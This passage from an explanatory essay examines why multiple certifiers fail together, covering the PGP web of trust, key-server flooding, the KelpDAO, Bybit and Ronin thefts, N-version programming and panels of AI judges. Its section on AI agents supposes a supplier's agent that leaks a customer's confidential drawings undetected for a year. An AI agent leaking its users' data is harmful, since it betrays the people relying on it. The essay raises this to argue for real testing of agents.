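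For marginal introducers this is a threshold rule with k fixed at three, so it becomes more lenient as Anna rates more people. Suppose an impostor asks all her marginal introducers to sign a false key, and each has an independent 10% chance of being fooled. The impostor gets the three signatures needed 0.1% of the time if Anna has three marginal introducers, 7% if she has ten, and 32% if she has twenty. Refusals don't appear on the key, so if three of the twenty signed, Anna would never learn that the other seventeen had refused.

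### Three signatures, one mistake

Introducers' mistakes may not be independent, either. Ben, Carla and David might all have seen the supposed Paul's forged passport at a key-signing party, where people check each other's identity documents before signing keys. Or Carla and David might have signed only because Ben introduced the man as Paul. In either case, the mistakes would have a common cause, and requiring more signatures from the same group would not keep the impostor out.

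Anna can't tell from the signatures how carefully anyone checked. Frank Eigler, a programmer quoted in *Re: kernel.org status* (Kletnieks, 2011), complained of this and concluded that the reliable part of the web was "only one hop deep".

There is some evidence that signatures cluster this way. Ulrich and colleagues used software to divide the web into communities of closely linked keys. With one method, the signatures in about 40% of the communities dated from within 30 days of each other, as key-signing parties would produce, but with another method the figure was only 12% to 14%. They also found that nearly half of the possible links between a key's immediate neighbours existed. This both helps and hurts, because people who know each other can better judge who is careful but are also more likely to rely on each other's checks.

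### Counting paths that share nobody

Some forms of dependence are visible in the signatures. Suppose Anna knows Ben, Carla and David only by reputation and trusts each of them marginally. She trusts Erik fully and relies on his signatures alone to identify their keys.

```
               ┌── Ben ────┐
Anna ── Erik ──┼── Carla ──┼── Paul
               └── David ──┘
```

Each line, read from left to right, is a signature on the next person's key. GnuPG still counts three marginal signatures and accepts Paul's key. But if Erik is dishonest, or a thief has his secret key, one person can create false keys for Ben, Carla and David and use them to sign a false key for Paul.

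*Path Independence for Authentication in Large-Scale Systems* (Reiter and Stubblebine, 1997) proposes counting disjoint paths, which are chains of signatures that share no intermediary. It also limits the length of each path, since each extra link adds a person who might be wrong. The diagram shows three paths, but they count as only one disjoint path because all three pass through Erik. If Anna checked David's key herself, her path through David to Paul would avoid Erik, and the count would rise to two. When k + 1 disjoint paths agree about a key, an attacker who controls only k intermediaries can't have forged it.

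Their second measure is the smallest number of intermediaries whose removal would break every path. In the diagram, that is also one. When path length is limited, this number can be higher than the number of disjoint paths, so it may reflect protection that the stricter disjoint-path count leaves out.

Finding the largest set of disjoint paths is computationally hard once the limit on path length is four or more. Reiter and Stubblebine therefore used shortcuts that might miss some paths but never report too many. Their web service PathServer opened in July 1996 and handled more than 2,000 searches in about four months. Users didn't have to trust it, because they could check every signature it returned with their own copy of PGP.

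PathServer could distinguish keys but not the people who held them, so one person with two keys could look like two people. Reiter and Stubblebine acknowledged that software can't generally detect when two intermediaries are, for example, "two close friends", and left it to users to discard suspicious paths. And if Ben, Carla and David had all seen the same forged passport, their signatures could still form three disjoint paths from Anna to the impostor. Reiter and Stubblebine's *Authentication Metric Analysis and Design* (1999) notes that ambiguity about what a certificate means can also make the benefit of several paths unclear.

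### How many keys people could verify

Ulrich and colleagues examined a copy of the key servers' database from December 2009. It contained 2.7 million keys, but only 325,410 of them, about 12%, were valid and had a valid signature connecting them to another key. These included a core of 44,952 keys in which a chain of signatures led from every key to every other.

People outside the core could verify very little. Of the roughly 280,000 connected keys outside it, only about 18,000 had a link leading into the core. Another 92,000 could be reached from the core, which let core members verify those keys but didn't help the keys' owners verify anyone else. Someone who collects signatures without giving any can't verify other people's keys. Exchanging signatures with a single member of the core would have solved the problem, but most people who had uploaded keys never did.

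Even in the core, the five-step limit kept three quarters of the keys from reaching more than about 30,500 others, or two thirds of the core. The best-connected key could reach 40,100. These figures are upper limits, because a chain is useful only to someone who trusts the introducers along it, and the key servers don't record that trust.

The shortage of signatures was probably a bigger problem. Most keys in the core had only one or two signatures, too few to satisfy the rule of three marginal introducers. Anyone who wanted to use one of these keys had to find a chain of fully trusted people, and a mistake by any of them could make the result wrong. So the web mostly did not provide the redundancy Zimmermann had hoped for.

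The web of trust did cope well with losing certifiers. Ulrich and colleagues had to remove about 14,000 keys at random to halve the core. Three organisations, including the German publisher Heise, had acted as certificate authorities within the web, but removing their keys still left 42,455 keys connected. No single certifier's bankruptcy could have harmed users the way DigiNotar's harmed its customers.

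### Fake keys and the flooding of the key servers

Key servers don't check whether a key belongs to the person named on it, so anyone can upload a look-alike key in someone else's name. A forger can also sign it with keys made for invented people. In a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, one reader imagined an attacker generating new keys for every Linux kernel developer and copying the pattern of signatures among them. The site's editor replied that the copies would lack a signature from a key the user already trusted (corbet, 2019, *Maintaining the kernel's web of trust*).

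This is the web's defence against Sybil attacks. Signatures from a thousand invented introducers don't count for Anna until she, or someone she trusts, vouches for one of their keys and she rates that introducer as trustworthy. But this helps only people who check the signatures. In the mailing-list exchange that includes *Re: Many vulnerabilities in GnuPG* (Funk, 2025), Peter Gutmann asked whether anything used the "cobweb of trust", or whether people just assumed their keys were good because anything else was too hard.

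Another weakness of the key servers was that anyone could add a signature to anyone else's key without the owner's permission, and the servers never deleted anything. PGP's developers designed them to keep everything because, in the early 1990s, they feared that governments would force server operators to replace people's keys. For the same reason, the servers regularly compared their records, so that a server that had lost an entry would get it back from the others.

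In the last week of June 2019, unknown attackers used this to flood the keys of two well-known OpenPGP developers, Robert J. Hansen and Daniel Kahn Gillmor, with bogus signatures. Hansen reported in *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack* that his key had nearly 150,000, about as many as the servers could handle. GnuPG became practically unusable when processing them. Gillmor's key had about 55,000, and he reported in *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding* that checking his signature on one software release took 145 seconds of processor time instead of less than one.

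The attack worked as long as GnuPG tried to process the signatures, even if nobody believed they were genuine. Hansen was particularly worried about Linux software updates, which many systems check with GnuPG. Flooding a supplier's key could stop its customers from installing updates.

Developers had known about this weakness for more than a decade, but nobody felt qualified to overhaul the server software. Having many independent operators protected the servers from governments, but it also made repairs very difficult because no central authority could make the operators install a new version.

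Part of the problem lay in GnuPG. Neal (2019), a developer of a newer OpenPGP program called Sequoia, found that Sequoia could import Hansen's flooded key in 5.1 seconds. Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, now offers Sequoia alongside GnuPG, according to *Ubuntu 26.10 Will Have a Rust-based GnuPG Replacement* (Rudra, 2026).

GnuPG's developers responded by making the program ignore, by default, other people's signatures on keys it receives from key servers. Koch (2019) announced the change, introduced in version 2.2.17, in *GnuPG 2.2.17 released to mitigate attacks on keyservers*. In a note preserved in Arch Linux's *Commit in gnupg/trunk (PKGBUILD self-sigs-only.patch)*, Koch acknowledged that this made the servers unusable for obtaining web-of-trust keys. Hansen recommended a new server, keys.openpgp.org, which did not distribute third-party signatures, so Anna could still find Paul's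 key there but not Ben, Carla and David's signatures on it.

### Who still signs keys

Debian, a volunteer project that produces a version of Linux, still holds key-signing parties, according to the exchange that Funk joined. Funk added the Linux kernel as another example. A developer needs signatures from two others to join the kernel's web. Konstantin Ryabitsev of the Linux Foundation, which supports the kernel's development, maintains the keys in a shared repository that has replaced the key servers for the kernel's web.

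The kernel's web of trust is also less decentralised than it sounds. According to corbet, a user needs to trust only the key of Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, because every other key can be traced back to it. This is convenient, but if that key were stolen, anyone who started from it alone could no longer rely on any chain of signatures.

Ryabitsev's *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide* says that "very few people understand" the web of trust and recommends combining it with trust on first use. With the latter, GnuPG accepts the first key it sees for a person and warns the user if a different one appears later. This can detect an impostor's key only if GnuPG saw the real key first. The guide also explains how to fetch keys automatically from the website of a person's email provider. That connection relies on website certificates, so users who do this are again trusting certificate authorities.

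A key's owner can also connect it to several accounts they control. *Keyoxide* (van de Meer, 2026) describes doing this with a domain name, an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and one on the messaging network Matrix. An impostor might have to take over several accounts, although one stolen laptop could give access to all of them.

### A proposed replacement for the kernel's web

The Linux Foundation wants to replace the Linux kernel's web of trust, partly because of the XZ attack. LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* describes how a fictitious developer, probably working for a state, spent two years becoming a maintainer of a popular Linux utility and nearly caused a disastrous malware attack. The foundation's chief executive called for a new system in October 2024 and announced the project in March 2025.

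LF Decentralized Trust, the part of the foundation responsible for the project, objects that the PGP web's graph of relationships has to be public and that signing keys by hand takes too much work to spread to thousands of projects. Under the new design, two developers who know each other exchange signed relationship credentials in private. A community such as the kernel project can also issue membership credentials, one per real person. The holder can then use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that they are a person without revealing who they are.

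In February 2026, the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman joined a session on the plan at LF Decentralized Trust's *LF Member Summit 2026* (2026). *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* (Reed, Gore and Montgomery, 2026), a talk scheduled for 7 October, described the PGP web as still in use and the replacement as ready for kernel.org to adopt. The foundation had planned for maintainers to review the replacement at their meeting on 8 October.

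Faster signing doesn't necessarily produce better evidence. In a one-day trial in February, 200 people made more than 650 new connections through an app that exchanged these credentials. A credential from a brief conversation is weak evidence of someone's identity, and many credentials from one event can share the same mistake, like signatures from a key-signing party. Proof of personhood might have exposed the invented developer in the XZ attack, but a state could assign a real person to the job instead.

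### Knowing an agent's owner is not enough

In 2011, while rebuilding their systems after a break-in, Linux kernel developers argued over what a signature on a key meant. One of them, tglx (2011), insisted that Torvalds's signature on a developer's key would show only that the key very probably belonged to that developer, and would not entitle the developer to an account on kernel.org.

The same limit applies to AI agents. A web of trust could help the manufacturer's purchasing agent confirm that it is dealing with the supplier's agent, but it could not show whether that agent will leak the manufacturer's drawings. Ben can check Paul's passport in a minute, and the answer rarely changes. But a company that has used the supplier's agent for a year may not know that the agent has been leaking its data. The supplier can also replace the agent's underlying model overnight and keep the same key.

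Passing such recommendations along a chain makes them even less reliable. Anna's rating of Ben reflects how carefully he checks identities, not whether he can test software or choose people who can. If his friend Carla reports that an agent behaved well, Anna learns only that Carla noticed nothing wrong when she used it, and Carla may not have given it anything confidential. To find out whether the agent leaks confidential drawings, someone has to test it with such drawings and repeat the test when the model changes.

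## Threshold approvals that failed: KelpDAO, Bybit and Ronin

The PGP web was usually too sparse for its threshold rule to work, but cryptocurrency firms enforce such rules with software that releases money as soon as enough approvals arrive. Reversing a payment is difficult or impossible. In 2022 thieves took more than $600 million from Ronin's bridge, a system for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains. They took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025 and about $292 million from KelpDAO's bridge in April 2026. In all three cases the software received as many valid signatures as its rule required.

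A threshold can use separate signatures or a split key. With separate signatures, each approver has their own key, and a program counts the valid signatures from keys on its list. The record shows which keys signed, so after a theft the owner knows which ones to investigate. With a split key, each approver holds a share of a single key, and any k of them can jointly produce one signature without ever putting the whole key in one place. This signature can look exactly like one person's, so checking it takes little computation and the approvers' names stay private, but an outsider may be unable to tell which approvers took part or whether the key was split at all. Splitting a key also doesn't guarantee that different people control the shares. Multichain, another bridge, used split keys, and its team said it lost control of the system after Chinese police detained its founder, according to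 *2.92 亿美元血案* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

### KelpDAO: one verifier was enough

KelpDAO, or Kelp, issues rsETH, a token that represents deposits of the cryptocurrency ether. Its bridge lets holders move rsETH between blockchains, which are shared ledgers with no built-in way to check each other's records. A program on the Ethereum blockchain keeps rsETH locked and releases it when it receives a message from another blockchain that someone there has given up the same amount.

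Kelp built the bridge on LayerZero, a system for sending such messages. Services called verifiers act as certifiers. They check that somebody really sent a message on the first blockchain, then sign an attestation for the second. Each application chooses its own verifiers and how many of them must approve a message. Kelp's bridge required only one verifier, run by LayerZero Labs, the company behind LayerZero.

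That verifier had some internal redundancy, because several servers signed with separate keys and a program counted their signatures. But LayerZero Labs held all the keys, and the servers relied on the same data sources for events on the first blockchain. Some of these sources were LayerZero Labs' own nodes (servers that answer queries about a blockchain), and others belonged to outside providers.

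LayerZero Labs' *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to 6 March, when someone tricked one of the company's developers into installing malicious software. The attacker used the developer's access to reach the company's nodes and altered two of them so that they returned false data to the verifier but correct data to the company's monitoring tools. On 18 April the attacker flooded the verifier's outside data sources with traffic until they stopped responding. The verifier fell back on the two corrupted nodes and signed a message about a transfer that had never happened. Kelp's bridge released 116,500 rsETH about an hour after the flood began.

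The thieves never stole a signing key. CrowdStrike and Mandiant, two security firms that LayerZero Labs hired, attributed the attack to North Korea with high confidence. In *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*, yyctrader reports Kelp's claim that the verifier also signed two more forged transactions, worth over $100 million, which failed because Kelp had already paused its contracts.

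The two corrupted nodes ran on separate groups of machines in different regions, which would have helped in a power cut, but one developer's access covered both. The outside sources were better protection, since the attacker never broke into them. They dropped out of the decision only because the verifier relied on whichever sources still responded. If a verifier lowers the number of sources it requires when some are offline, an attacker can knock honest sources offline instead of corrupting them, which is usually far easier. A verifier that requires a fixed number of independent sources stops signing when too many are offline. LayerZero Labs has since changed its verifier to require agreement among several independent sources from both internal and external providers.

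### Who chose the threshold

Kelp's setting was common. Dune, a blockchain analytics company, examined about 2,665 application contracts that had been active on LayerZero in the previous 90 days. ForkLog (2026) quotes its result:

| Verifiers required | Share of application contracts |
|---|---|
| One | 47% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three or more | About 5% |

LayerZero and Kelp disagree about who was responsible for Kelp's use of a single verifier. The day after the theft, LayerZero wrote in its *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) that Kelp had been advised to use several. On 5 May Kelp replied that LayerZero's staff had reviewed its settings in eight discussions over two and a half years without warning it of a serious risk. Kelp published a screenshot in which a LayerZero employee had no objection to Kelp's using the "defaults", which Kelp says meant one verifier. CoinDesk's *Kelp claims that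 LayerZero approved the setup it blamed for $292 million* (2026) notes that the screenshot had not been authenticated. But CoinDesk also found that LayerZero's quickstart guide and example configuration listed LayerZero Labs' verifier as the only one required.

LayerZero told CoinDesk that almost all its defaults used several verifiers, and that any single verifier listed in a template was a dummy that rejected every message until the developer chose real ones. It added that Kelp had started with several verifiers and then reduced them to one. LayerZero's final report gives the earlier setting as 2-of-2. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, since Kelp may have lowered its own threshold while LayerZero's staff knew and raised no objection. On 8 May LayerZero (2026) conceded that it had made a mistake in letting its verifier act alone for high-value transactions.

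Regardless of who suggested the setting, Kelp was the party that wanted its messages approved, and it was free to decide how many approvals they needed. Kelp had reason to be careful with its own business, but much of the loss fell on others. Aave, a lending service, faced an estimated $124 million to $230 million in bad debt from the theft, according to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026). Kelp had its contracts audited, but Runtime Verification, a company that audits such software, points out that the audit didn't cover the number of verifiers, so a lender who relied on it would not have learned how many Kelp used.

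LayerZero Labs had little incentive to object, either. Applications pay verifiers, so a verifier that turned away single-verifier customers would have lost income. Before the theft, LayerZero Labs' verifier signed for any configuration a customer chose. If the supplier in the earlier example could decide how many certificates its agent had to show, it would have a similar reason to choose just one. The manufacturer should set that number, since its drawings are at risk.

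LayerZero Labs' verifier no longer signs for any application that requires no other verifier. In May, LayerZero also promised to raise its default settings to five verifiers where possible and at least three everywhere. According to its *Ongoing Security Updates 7/10* (2026), it had completed the scheduled move to a minimum of three by 10 July, with about 0.5% of routes between blockchains remaining.

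These measures leave some gaps. An application can still require only one verifier, as long as LayerZero doesn't operate it. Kelp announced that it would move to Chainlink's competing system, so LayerZero's new rules will no longer protect rsETH holders. Defaults can also matter less to applications that choose their own settings. *LayerZero Bridge Security Upgrade*, a proposal on the forum of one such application, OlympusDAO, would require four verifiers. It reports that LayerZero's checklist now recommends requiring at least one verifier that LayerZero doesn't operate.

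### Bybit: three signers, one interface

Bybit had set a higher threshold, requiring at least three authorised signers to approve any payment from the wallet that held a large part of its reserves. On 21 February 2025, the signers approved what looked like a routine internal transfer and unknowingly gave thieves control of the wallet. LayerZero Labs attributes this theft to the same North Korean group that later attacked its own verifier.

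All the signers used the website of Safe{Wallet}, a popular program for collecting several people's approvals. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the thieves altered the website through a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer. The site worked normally for other customers, but when one of Bybit's signers approved a payment from the targeted wallet, it had them sign a different transaction from the one on the screen.

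Each signer still had a chance to notice, because signers typically approve a transaction on a separate device or program that may show what they are about to sign. But the important part of this transaction was code that people can't easily read, and some devices can't display such details at all. Rivas and colleagues could not establish exactly what Bybit's signers saw. The most suspicious visible sign was an unusual type of operation, but Bybit had legitimately used the same type in January.

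Requiring more signers would have helped only by giving more people a chance to spot the same obscure discrepancy. If each signer independently had a 20% chance of noticing it and stopping the payment, the theft would still have succeeded 51% of the time with three signers (0.8³) and 41% with four (0.8⁴).

A better remedy is to give signers a second source of information. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* recommends recalculating the transaction's fingerprint on a separate, secure computer and comparing it with the one on the signing device. Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet that can make only ordinary transfers, so signers can read what they are approving. They also suggest automatically checking transactions against fixed rules, which might have blocked the unusual operation even if every signer missed it.

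LayerZero has taken a similar approach with its own approvals. Its signers calculate the fingerprint on their own machines, so a compromised central server can't slip in a different transaction. Each signer also runs their own program to look for anomalies and doesn't tell the others what it checks. These checks are harder for an attacker to prepare for than a shared website, but all the signers still use the same LayerZero software to sign.

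### Ronin: five keys, one organisation

Ronin is a blockchain built for the online game Axie Infinity. Nine validators held keys to its bridge, and a withdrawal needed five signatures. This threshold looked like the strongest of the three, since a thief would apparently have to compromise five validators.

But Sky Mavis, the company that developed the game, controlled four of the nine keys. A fifth belonged to the Axie DAO, a separate organisation connected with the game. During a busy period the DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf, and nobody withdrew the permission when the arrangement ended. In March 2022 thieves who had broken into Sky Mavis's systems used its four keys and this leftover permission to collect the five signatures required.

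Crosschain Risk Framework's *Decentralization* (2023), part of a guide to assessing bridges, uses Ronin to illustrate that if one party controls all but one of the keys needed, an attacker has to compromise only that party and one other. More generally, if one party controls m keys and everyone else holds one each, an attacker who needs k signatures must compromise k − m + 1 parties, for any m from 1 to k. Ronin required five signatures and Sky Mavis controlled four keys, so an attacker had to compromise 5 − 4 + 1 = 2 parties. Once Sky Mavis could also sign for the DAO, m was five, and compromising Sky Mavis alone was enough.

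Concentrated keys also make a bridge more vulnerable to outages. With nine independent operators, a 5-of-9 rule tolerates the loss of any four. But Sky Mavis held four of Ronin's nine keys, so if it had gone offline, losing one more validator would have stopped the bridge.

Ronin's validators used separate signatures, which are supposed to show who approved. In practice, such signatures identify only the keys. An outsider could not have learned from the signature count that one company, Sky Mavis, could use five of the keys without also knowing about its arrangements with the DAO.

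### The advertised and the true threshold

The advertised threshold is the number of approvals a system requires. The true threshold is the smallest number of separately protected parties or components that an attacker must take over to obtain those approvals. It resembles Reiter and Stubblebine's count of the intermediaries whose removal would break every PGP path. To calculate it, an investigator has to list each approver's dependencies, including its data sources, its software and the people who control its key, and look for any that approvers share.

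| Case | Approvals required | Main weakness | Separate compromises that were enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| KelpDAO | 1 verifier | Threshold set too low | 1, with a flood of traffic to silence honest sources |
| Bybit | 3 signers | Shared view of the evidence | 1, provided no signer noticed |
| Ronin | 5 of 9 validators | Shared control of the keys | 1, or 2 without the leftover permission |

Kelp's advertised threshold was accurate. The rule required one verifier, and the attacker only had to compromise that verifier's data. A second verifier with its own data sources would probably have prevented the theft, since the attacker would have had to deceive both at once. But a second verifier that read the same nodes would have signed the same false message, as Bybit's second and third signers did.

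Raising Ronin's threshold from five signatures to six would have forced the thieves to compromise one more validator. Taking keys away from Sky Mavis would have protected Ronin more. If nine unconnected organisations had each held one key, and shared no software or other weak point, the thieves would have had to compromise five separate organisations, as the advertised threshold implied.

According to LayerZero's *Ongoing Security Updates* (2026), verifiers that use the company's service for submitting attestations run variants of the same checking program, so one bug could cause errors in several verifiers. LayerZero is writing a second version in another programming language, and its own verifier will require both versions to agree.

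The count must also include anyone who can change the rule. According to LayerZero Labs' report, the verifiers for Kelp's bridge could be chosen from an ordinary account, the kind that a single key controls. A thief with that key could have replaced the verifiers with one of their own, so even a 3-of-3 rule would have had a true threshold of one. Kelp might have split the key among several people, but nobody could tell that from the account. LayerZero recommends requiring several people's signatures to change these settings.

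Applications that accept LayerZero's defaults depend on LayerZero Labs in the same way, because its staff can change which verifiers the defaults contain. In May, such a change needed signatures from three of five keyholders. LayerZero planned to raise that to five of seven in June and seven of ten by the end of the summer. Requiring more keyholders to sign makes it harder to steal enough keys one at a time. But if all the keyholders rely on one company's systems, control of that company can still be enough to get around a default that requires three independent verifiers. LayerZero says its defaults are for testing and advises applications to set their own.

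Kelp also alleges that ten addresses had administrative rights over both LayerZero Labs' verifier and Nethermind's on 8 April. CoinDesk had not verified this. LayerZero Labs says that administrators in its standard design can delay messages or take a verifier's fees, but can't forge an attestation or change the list of signers. Shared administrators would therefore make it easier to stop both verifiers at once, but wouldn't reduce the number of compromises needed for a forgery.

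### What a higher threshold costs

Requiring more verifiers lets each of them stop a payment. In *Production DVN Configuration*, LayerZero warns that under a 2-of-2 rule all messages stall if either verifier goes offline. A dishonest verifier can also block messages by refusing to sign.

Suppose each verifier is offline 1% of the time, independently of the others:

| Rule | Verifiers an attacker must compromise | Time the bridge is stopped |
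|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 1 | 1% |
| 2-of-2 | 2 | 2.0% |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 3.0% |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 4.9% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 0.03% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 0.001% |

A bridge that pays for spare verifiers can therefore be both safer and more reliable than one with a single verifier. A 3-of-5 rule takes as many compromises to defeat as a 3-of-3 rule, and it almost never stops the bridge. But adding verifiers without raising the number of required approvals also makes approval easier.

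LayerZero allows a setup in between, where some verifiers are compulsory and others can replace one another. For medium-value uses, it recommends two compulsory verifiers plus one of two optional ones. The bridge keeps working if one optional verifier fails, but stops if either compulsory one does. Under the same 1% assumption, it would be down about 2% of the time, about the same as a 2-of-2 bridge.

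The spare verifiers also have to be ready to work. Crosschain Risk Framework notes that if a bridge pays only for the signatures it uses, and acts as soon as it has enough, the fastest signers may earn nearly all the money. The slower ones then have little reason to stay online, and a nominal 3-of-5 bridge may stop when one of its usual three fails. Paying every signer avoids this but costs more, and someone must then check that the unused signers are running.

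Raising the threshold on a running system also causes delays. LayerZero expected about 15 minutes of downtime for applications on default settings when it moved them to three verifiers. Messages in transit can get stuck too. According to LayerZero, only the verifiers on the sender's list are notified and paid when a message is sent, but delivery depends on the verifiers the receiver requires when the message arrives. If the receiver adds a verifier in between, the message lacks that verifier's approval and can't be delivered.

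Some blockchains may have no second verifier to add. In May CoinDesk found two blockchains, Dinari and Skale, for which LayerZero's documentation listed only LayerZero Labs' own verifier. An application on either one must find or run another verifier, or do without the service.

Stricter rules about data sources have a similar drawback. If the attacker who flooded the outside sources in April tried again, LayerZero Labs' verifier should now refuse to sign because too few independent sources agree. The attacker would get no money but could still halt transfers for as long as the flood lasted. For a bridge holding hundreds of millions of dollars, a halt is plainly better than a theft, though the delay might also hurt customers who need to move money urgently.

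Trail of Bits also suggests time-locks, which hold back an approved transfer so the owner has time to cancel it. They delay legitimate transfers too, so a firm might use them only for large ones. A time-lock would have given Bybit a chance to discover what its signers had really approved, and Kelp's quick pause did stop further losses. But a delay helps only if someone uses it to check with a source that the attacker doesn't control. LayerZero Labs' verifier already waited for the first blockchain to confirm each transfer before signing, but in April it relied on the corrupted nodes to report that confirmation.

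## Separately written programs and panels of AI judges that fail together

After each of these thefts, investigators could identify what the approvers shared, whether a website, a set of data sources or an owner. But certifiers can also be wrong together when they share no such component. Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when some hoped to make critical programs reliable by having several teams each write their own version.

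In N-version programming, as they called it, the teams work from one specification without talking to each other. The programs all run on the same input and the system acts on the majority's answer, so a mistake in one does no harm if most of the others avoid it. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its wing slats and flaps. Swedish State Railways used two such programs around Gothenburg and turned signals red whenever they disagreed. Some supporters argued that each program would then need less testing, because the comparison would catch its errors. This works only if programs written independently also fail independently.

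### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program for a simple missile-defence system. Given a set of radar echoes, the program had to check fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether the echoes fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work. Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a different set, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

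Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a well-tested reference program. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 yes-or-no outputs was wrong. Six programs never failed, and the average program failed on 702 inputs, or 0.07%.

Even independent programs sometimes fail together by chance. The expected number of inputs on which two or more fail is the total minus those on which none or exactly one should fail, both calculated from the 27 failure rates. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts this number at 127, but the actual number was 1,255. If failures were independent, three or more programs would be expected to fail together on less than one input in the million. They did so on 704, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

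Some students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is sound in pure mathematics but not at the limited precision the programs used. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher or classroom could not explain them. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification either, since an earlier project had exposed its ambiguities.

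About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If the second explanation is right, testing each certifier more thoroughly would make it more accurate but could make the certifiers' remaining errors more alike.

### The objections and the reply

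Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students repeatedly criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered them nearly five years after first publishing it, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics said that a later UCLA experiment had found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied that they could find no sign that the experiment had tested for independence, and that identical faults were the wrong thing to count. A vote goes wrong when programs fail on the same input, and quite different faults can cause that. Programs that share a fault may also rarely fail together. Four programs contained the cosine mistake, but it made more than one of them fail together on only eight inputs.

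Critics also objected that students had written the programs casually and tested them too little. But these programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, and UCLA had also used students. In the 1986 experiment, the most experienced real-time programmer's program shared several faults with other programs.

The critics also thought Knight and Leveson's six-page specification left too little room for different designs, compared with the 64-page one in the critics' own experiment. Knight and Leveson answered that theirs was short because it did not suggest any algorithms. They said the longer one told programmers how to do much of the work, which would make their programs more alike.

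A group led by David Eckhardt of NASA later tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that they fail independently. One of the critics, John Kelly, took part. The original result, however, came from small programs for a single problem, and Knight and Leveson had said from the start that it might not extend to others.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to five AI coding systems running 23 models in total, and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. When these were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

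Using different programming languages hardly helped. Shape of Code counted the inputs on which at least two programs in the same language failed, and found 426 for Pascal and 424 each for Python and Rust. At least 416 of the 429 inputs must therefore have caused joint failures in all three languages. Ron and colleagues trace many of the failures to parts of the specification that are especially hard or ambiguous.

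### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together without sharing any code. They imagine a large population of programmers who could have written the program. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the share of these programmers whose program would fail on it. A randomly chosen programmer's program fails with probability p, the average of θ over all inputs.

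Now choose two programmers independently. On a given input, both programs fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

probability that both fail = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ.

If the programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be only p². The actual probability equals p² only if the variance is zero, meaning that every input is equally hard. Choosing the programmers independently is therefore not enough to make their programs fail independently.

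Suppose every program handles 99% of inputs correctly, and each input in the other 1% makes one program in ten fail. A single program then fails on 0.1% of inputs. If their failures were statistically independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million. Instead, they both fail on one in 10,000, a hundred times as often, even though neither programmer copied from the other and most programs handle even the hard inputs correctly.

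Larger groups fall even further short of what independence predicts. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single program fails on about two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of programmers' programs to fail. A majority vote among five programs cuts failures by a factor of about 100, but if the programs failed independently, the factor would be more than 100,000. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen programs, whereas five would be enough under independence.

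Eckhardt and Lee also proved that if no input would make more than half of all programmers' programs fail, a majority vote among an odd number of programs does at least as well, on average, as a single program. If an input would make more than half fail, adding programs to the vote makes the majority more likely to be wrong about that input, as with the very deceptive agents in the first section.

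The students' programs seem to have been mostly in the favourable range. If a group of three fails whenever two or more of its programs are wrong, the 1986 counts give an average of about 37 failures per million inputs across all possible groups. That is a nineteenth of the 702 for a single program, but if the programs had failed independently, the average would have been about one per million. The coding agents gained less, with Ron and colleagues reporting that majority voting among three programs reduced the average from 387 failures to 131, although 68% of the possible groups never failed.

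These comparisons are with an average program. Six of the students' programs had no failures, so no group of three could have beaten them. But the acceptance tests could not have identified those six, because every program had passed its own set of 200. A buyer who can't tell which program is best may still gain from a vote. Knight and Leveson added that researchers had rarely checked whether the money for extra programs would be better spent on testing or mathematical verification.

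### Nine AI judges

Developers now use language models as judges to grade other models' output or choose the better of two answers. A certifier would rely on the same kind of judgement if it had a model read the transcripts of an agent's tests. Panels of models from different companies look like a cheap way to get independent opinions.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek). In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the most common label counted as correct. Kohli repeated the test with 1,000 items from each of two similar datasets, and with 1,000 items from RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two replies.

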